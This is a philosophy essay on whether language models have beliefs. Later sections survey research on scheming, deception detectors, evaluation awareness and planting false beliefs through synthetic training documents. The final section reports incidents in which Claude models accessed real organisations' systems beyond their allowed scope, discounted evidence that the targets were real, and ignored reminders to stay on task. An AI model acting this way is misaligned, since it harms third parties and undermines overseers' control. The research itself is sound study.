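Critics objected that on this view even thermostats have beliefs, since we can predict what one will do by supposing that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett answered by comparing a thermostat with a lectern. We could say that a lectern believes it is standing in the best place in the world and wants to stay there, but this predicts nothing we did not already expect. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat helps us predict it a little, but it is hard to say what the beliefs are about, because the same device could control the water level in a tank. Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it eyes to notice people shivering, letting it learn the temperature by being told, and teaching it that Winnipeg is cold in December. Each addition reduces the number of things its states could be about. Dennett thought that real belief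 does not begin at any particular step, so a thermostat differs from a person only in degree, though the difference is very large.

A language model is much further along this path than a thermostat, because what it writes about winter is connected with what it writes about Canada, heating bills and coats. But some of Dennett's additions connected the thermostat with the room, and a model trained only on text has no similar connections to the things it writes about. Dennett's view also makes it harder than Davidson's does to say that an observer is justified but wrong to attribute beliefs to a heat-seeking missile. For Dennett, the observer is wrong only if the attribution predicts badly or another explanation does better.

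Lederman and Mahowald give three criteria for this comparison. An explanation should predict accurately, cover many different circumstances and be easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy but does not help us predict when apples will fall. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that turned users' remarks into questions by simple rules, might persuade someone for an hour that it had beliefs. But a description of its rules would predict its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it would.

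A language model's mechanism has no such simple description. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask about Lu, it may write that Lu teaches students and reads French. In principle we could predict this from the training data and the numbers inside the network, but in practice it is far easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor. Attributing beliefs helps even when the model makes things up. If it writes that Lu teaches at Harvard, without evidence, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald accept that if a model gave wildly inconsistent answers about everything, it would have no beliefs.

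But they do not consider the rival explanation that the model writes what a well-informed person would probably write. This explanation is almost as easy to use, makes the same predictions about Lu, and adapts easily when a prompt asks the model to play a convinced flat-earther. To show that the model itself has the beliefs, an interpreter needs cases where the two explanations make different predictions.

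### Names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald also argue from names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, its reference did not come from the training text, where by assumption nobody had used the name for him. They think a model could also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and then describe it using those names.

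On Kripke's theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something. So either GPT-4 had such an intention, or the theory needs changing, or the name refers to nobody. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a human could have supplied the intention, most obviously the user, who asked for a name for whoever the description fits. They reply that if a random text generator had produced the same prompt, "Marion Starlight" would still have referred to Robespierre. This is an intuition about a strange case, and someone who does not share it can credit the user with the intention. Lederman and Mahowald say only that such names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, as interpretationists understand them, and they doubt that models are conscious.

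### Evidence of stable goals

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, since on their view to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If a model only answered questions about Lu, its answers would therefore be weak evidence of belief, so Goldstein and Levinstein look for behavior that a goal would explain.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024), who had two versions of ChatGPT play games from economics. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The older version tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. The newer one did not change its offers, but it tended to ask for less as responder if it had already made proposals. Goldstein and Levinstein think these results suggest that models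 can plan around other players, but find them inconclusive because small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, and nobody knows how well such strategies would hold up under those changes. The experiments themselves could be evidence of instability, since a player with a settled goal might make the same offer whichever role it had played before.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today need not share the goals of the one that wrote poetry yesterday. The second is that the model may have a single goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. The second reply is risky because an interpreter who can dismiss any conflicting output as insincere can make almost any goal fit the model's behavior.

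Agents that write software provide better evidence. They divide a large task into parts, edit several files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Attributing a goal helps prediction most in these cases of failure. If a test fails, an observer who assumes that the agent wants working code can predict that it will look for the fault, without knowing which commands it will use. Like the husband in Dennett's story, the agent could reach the same result by many routes. A model that works longer without help meets more obstacles, which give the observer more chances to check the goal she has attributed.

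Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless have three reservations. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than a unified set of desires. The point about users seems weak, since employees also work towards goals that other people set. The lack of memory limits how long a belief can last, but it does not rule out beliefs within a session, and developers can have an agent save notes for the next one. The patchwork is a more serious problem. An agent that spends hours trying to get code working may pursue a different goal after a small change in its instructions, so its behaviour on a long task is evidence of a goal for that task but weaker evidence of what the model wants in general.

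### From an answer to a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers us when we ask for the capital of France, rather than from interpretationism or any other theory of mind. They then rely on connections between mental capacities: answering a question involves knowing something, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

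Cappelen and Dever reject the common reply that a chatbot is just a program for completing text. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but that does not make him just a basketball player. They also deny that a chatbot's strange mistakes show that it has no mind, because children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts and desires.

These replies are good, though the arguments they answer are bad, but the case for ChatGPT's beliefs depends on the opening observation that it answers questions. Davidson's traveller could say that the airline's computer had answered her question about Flight 19, yet Davidson denied that the computer knew when the flight left. If "answer" applies to that computer, answering does not obviously involve knowledge. A sceptic who thinks that only something that knows what it is saying can answer will deny that we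 can observe ChatGPT answering. Cappelen and Dever share Davidson's holism, but they infer the rest of a network of mental states from the answer, whereas he denied that the computer had knowledge because other parts of the network were missing.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue more modestly that we should trust our ordinary attributions of beliefs and desires to chatbots until we have a special reason not to. If we had exchanged letters for years with a pen-pal we had never met, we would conclude that the pen-pal had a mind. They think it would be arbitrary to withdraw this conclusion merely because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. They are more cautious about consciousness, which they regard as more demanding than belief.

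A special reason might be that a model's abilities break down when the task changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can count against an attribution, but only if nothing else explains them better. For example, some models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because models process tokens and not single letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Another reason might be how a model came to behave as it does, but they do not think this is decisive either.

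The model's origin may still weaken the presumption that it has beliefs. We take a pen-pal's letters as evidence of beliefs partly because, among people, such letters normally come from someone who has them. Developers trained the chatbot on letters like these, so it would probably write in a similar way whether or not it had beliefs. Its fluent conversation is therefore weaker evidence of belief than a stranger's would be, though this does not show that the chatbot has no beliefs. An agent's response when its code fails is harder to explain away as an imitation of how people write.

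### Quasi-beliefs and beliefs with an asterisk

Some philosophers keep the interpreter's method but do not claim that it finds real beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that chatbots are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that interpretationists define belief itself this way, while Chalmers uses the definition only for a new term. Congdon's example is that Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important. Chalmers also holds that these states belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. This fits the suggestion that the chess player and the poet are separate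 agents.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that belief depends only on what is near the surface. Someone is an extravert if she is disposed to act, think and feel like one, whatever her brain is like inside, and he thinks that belief works the same way. Because his surface includes conscious experience, he doubts that a system without any could fully believe. For chatbots he proposes "belief*", with an asterisk, which leaves experience out. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it does the following, at least for the most part:

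- it says so when asked, and when the fact matters to another answer;
- it rarely denies it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- it draws further conclusions from it where they are relevant;
- it keeps to it unless it receives new evidence.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel found that ChatGPT 4.5's answers sometimes favored waffles over eggs and sometimes the reverse. A single answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the element two places to the right of manganese first as iron and then as cobalt. He concluded that the models probably had no beliefs* about these subjects, though he thought such models might well believe* that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models have since replaced both, but the conditions for belief* apply to any model.

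The prefix and the asterisk postpone the question of real belief, as Chalmers intends. A programmer can then say that a model quasi-believes a file is in a certain folder without first settling what belief is. For Dennett, a system that meets the definition of quasi-belief already believes, so there would be no further question to settle. Davidson would still ask how the model learned its words, and Schwitzgebel would ask whether it is conscious. The new vocabulary also does not help with a model whose answers are too unstable to interpret, since such a model has no quasi-beliefs either. Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if the model has none on subjects where it keeps changing its answers.

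Schwitzgebel expects people to eventually drop the asterisk from "believe*". If someone moves a patient's pills out of a drawer while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot goes back to that drawer, it will be natural to say that the robot thinks the pills are still there. After enough talk like this, "believe" may come to mean what "believe*" means now. People would then agree that robots believe things, but they could still disagree about whether robots are conscious.

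## Over-charitable readings of model outputs and how to test them

Someone willing to say that a nursing robot thinks the pills are in the drawer can still be wrong about what it thinks. Davidson's principle of charity is meant to keep interpreters from finding too much error in a speaker. With language models, the more likely mistake is an over-charitable reading, which credits a system with more belief, consistency or good sense than the evidence supports.

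### Why fluent text is weaker evidence from a model

A sentence is evidence of a belief only to the extent that a speaker with the belief is more likely to produce it than a speaker without it. If Kurt talks sensibly for an hour about rain, trains and his sister's wedding, the only good explanation is that he knows about these things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces this inference to Descartes, who thought that using words appropriately in endlessly varied situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought. The inference was safe in practice because no machine could talk like that.

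A model trained on human text would write in much the same way whether or not it had beliefs, as the pen-pal example showed. Readers also supply meaning themselves, as the islander did with the octopus's replies. Freire and colleagues call the resulting impression of a mind "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, though they accept that it may sometimes be correct.

What a model writes about itself is weaker evidence still. If a friend says she is tired, we normally have good reason to believe her. But *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) points out that human writing is full of such remarks, so a model trained on it will produce them whether or not they are true of the model. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending-machine business in its offices, the model claimed to have visited an address in person and offered to deliver goods in a blue blazer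 and a red tie.

Dennett's theory makes beliefs comparatively easy to attribute, but he was alarmed by AI systems that pass for human. In a 2023 article in The Atlantic he called them "counterfeit people", compared making them to forging money, and wanted heavy legal penalties for it. He thought people could hardly help taking the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly. The warning is consistent with his theory, which justifies the stance by how well it predicts behaviour, because a chatbot can prompt people to adopt the stance even when it predicts the chatbot's behaviour poorly.

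### Roles, excuses and motives

One error is to credit a model with a belief when its output comes from a role or from the wording of the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem because testing a lie detector requires knowing what the supposed liar believes. In one existing test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent after a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were. The test counts this as a lie, but the answer also described the agent snapping to attention and locking eyes with the president, as a story would.

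Smith and colleagues then told models playing such parts that they could stop, and asked them about themselves. The models almost always went back to describing themselves as Gemini. But when the prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, a rival model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make it drop the claim. Gemini gave up the claim much more easily when it had only been asked to pretend to be Qwen. From this difference, they concluded that the model wasn't merely being obedient, and that the plain statement had probably changed what it believed about itself. The difference doesn't rule out obedience, however, because an obedient model might also treat the two prompts differently. Only one was a request to pretend, and a pretence can end. On either explanation, a short prompt changed what the model seemed to believe about its identity.

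Another error is to explain away inconsistency. When a model contradicts itself, a sympathetic reader can say that it misunderstood the question, that it was playing along, or that the two answers came from different agents. Any of these may be true, but a reader who always accepts one of them can never discover that the model has no settled belief. The interpreter in the first section did better by showing Kurt the sprinkler. If a model misunderstood a question, asking it more clearly should remove the contradiction.

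Readers also assume good motives, which Davidson's charity never required. Smith and colleagues discuss a test in which a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 chose a wrong letter, which looked like an attempt to protect others by deceiving a dangerous user. But it often then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which would have ruined the deception. Smith and colleagues suggest that the behavior came from a conflict between refusing and following the instruction to give one letter.

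### The signing apes

Attributing bad motives can also go beyond the evidence. In AI research, "scheming" means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The researchers were delighted, but they had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange, in no grammatical order.

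Summerfield and colleagues think that many studies of scheming also rely on striking anecdotes, lack proper controls and describe the results in mental terms that the experiments do not support. One of their examples is a study of "evaluation awareness", in which researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them. Summerfield and colleagues object that a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The criticism is fair, because the experiment tested how well models classify transcripts. To find out whether a model applies the same ability to its own situation, researchers would have to observe it while it performs tasks.

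In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects more broadly that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states, because a coherent story about a system's behaviour can be false. For example, we could explain a robot vacuum's route by saying that it wants to find dust, even though it has no desires. DeVita would replace belief with a neutral "B-state", in which a system responds to a query by using information it has learned to produce an output and a degree of certainty between 0 and 1.

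An interpretationist can reply that, as with ELIZA, a description of the program explains the vacuum's behaviour better. DeVita also assumes that "belief" refers to states of living brains, which interpretationists deny. The neutral vocabulary does not help us find out whether a model is playing a part, because a model that claims to be Qwen with 95% certainty would seem to be in a B-state either way.

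### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking for beliefs inside the model, as patterns of internal activity that mark sentences as true or false and that the model uses in producing its output. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program. Researchers feed the model sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and record the numbers at some stage of the model's calculation. They then train the probe to sort the true sentences from the false ones using only those numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief.

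To meet the accuracy condition, a probe must be mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned, such as the capitals of large countries. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this condition with charity, since Davidson's interpreter also begins with easy matters such as the weather. But a probe could meet it by detecting something that only correlates with truth, such as whether a claim is easy to check online or whether most Westerners believe it.

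To be coherent, a probe that classes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true must also class "Spain's capital is Madrid" as true and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as false. Some early probes failed this test badly. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Uniformity requires the same probe to work for plants and arithmetic as well as for capitals. Without it, a probe's success with Madrid might show only that the model stores facts about cities in a convenient way. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity, since one study found that a model represented truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities.

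A model uses the mark only if the mark affects what the model does. To test this, researchers could alter the model's internal activity so that the probe reads "false", then ask the model where a tourist should go to see the Spanish parliament. If the model still recommends Madrid, it was probably relying on something other than the mark.

All four criteria are matters of degree, and a model that met none of them might still behave as if it believed that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Dennett would count that as believing it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief do not require internal representations. They examine a model's internal states because they think its behaviour is a poor guide to its beliefs, and that its internal states can be inspected in a way that a person's cannot.

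### Planting false beliefs

Researchers can also test attributions by trying to give a model a belief and checking how deeply the model holds it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to absurdities such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. The paper also discusses a model trained to accept that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

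They tried three ways of implanting each claim in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. They put a persuasive passage in the prompt, choosing the best of 20. They edited the parts of the network associated with the fact. They also trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Then they set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false and to reason from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

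Editing the network mostly failed. Models that had the claim only in their prompt used it in their work but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on the documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the challenger. Models held the absurd claims less firmly. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

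The prompted models show how easily an interpreter could mistake a prompt's effect for a belief. Someone who watched one write code for the oven would have seen it act on the false temperature, and only the later argument would have revealed how readily it gave up the claim. Resisting argument isn't enough to establish belief either, since a model could repeat a slogan under any pressure without ever acting on it. The gravity case is harder because the evidence supports only the claim that the model relies on different laws in different tasks, not that it "really" believes the true law or the false one.

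A later experiment, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to make beliefs from prompts more robust. It trained a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact stated in the prompt each time. For comparison, it trained 25 other models without the prompt, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The new method worked better than prompting a model without this training, but the model still abandoned the resulting beliefs when someone pushed back over several turns.

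These experiments also raise a problem for Davidson's form of charity. An interpreter who assumes that a speaker is mostly right would first look for the true belief that cakes bake at 350°F. Under David Lewis's principle, the interpreter instead attributes the errors that we would have made with the subject's evidence and training. Someone who knew about the 40,000 documents would then expect the false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to reasonableness because accuracy is easier to test, but allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on artificial data.

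### Looking inside and watching behaviour

Lewis also disagreed with Davidson about what evidence the interpreter has. In a 1974 reply to Davidson's essay, he imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Davidson's interpreter has only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings.

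Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Lewis's problem to AI. His interpreter starts from computational facts, such as the network's structure, connection strengths, activity and history, and from relevant facts about its surroundings. From these, the interpreter tries to produce a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers wants the log to show which attitude the system has as well as what the attitude is about. If a system represents that banks often refuse loans to a certain group, it matters a great deal whether it believes this or is trying to bring it about.

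No such log exists, but Chalmers sees a first step in research on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When researchers altered that activity so that a black piece registered as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The method is limited because a probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect.

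Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that studying a model's internals cannot come before studying its behaviour. They distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent but privately doubt it. Acceptance can be accurate, fairly coherent, present across many subjects and useful for guiding action, so it could pass all of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Friedman and Duede tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief should stay the same when the practical stakes change and should respond to new evidence, while acceptance varies with the purpose. A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" is too coarse to detect this difference.

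They therefore recommend observing a model across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and amounts of earlier text, before deciding what to look for inside it. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

Friedman and Duede seem right that researchers should study a model's behaviour before its internal patterns. A researcher who has not seen how belief and acceptance differ in behaviour will not know which internal pattern to call a belief. But Smith and colleagues point out that questioning works poorly on a model that is keeping up a lie, because its further answers will support the lie. In that case, internal evidence might reveal what questioning misses, if researchers have first checked their tools on cases where the behaviour was clear.

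### Models that called the real world a simulation

A series of incidents at Anthropic shows why these choices matter. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed them largely to the models' apparent false belief that the targets were part of the simulation.

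In September, in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim that the models believed they were in a simulation. The claim had been a natural one, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that everything was simulated, and the belief would have explained their conduct and made it fairly innocent. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and now judged that the models had discounted evidence against the simulation and had been reckless.

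The July reading was wrong about Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company and had assumed without checking that the exercise covered it. Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. Anthropic took each output that this model had received from the systems it was using and showed it, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Summerfield and colleagues had warned about this gap between classifying material and applying the result to one's own situation.

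The gap does not prove bias by itself. The fresh copies had not read the instructions describing a simulation, and a model that had read them could reasonably discount realistic details, as a pilot in a flight simulator does. Anthropic's replays of parts of the incident with stronger signs that the system was real are more telling. At one point, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. If it had gone ahead only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often. This test applies Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use to behaviour.

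Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question was presented as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the system simulated, a tool that translates internal activity into sentences gave signs that the system was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output can be fabricated. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, so it would be a mistake to replace the innocent reading with one in which the model lied deliberately.

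Mythos 5's talk of a simulation was also connected to what it did. When Anthropic inserted an unqualified statement that the target was a live system on the public internet, the model always gave up its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Perhaps the model sincerely believed what suited it, as people can. But another experiment suggests that much of its persistence had little to do with what it believed about the target. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already been doing the same thing in earlier turns.
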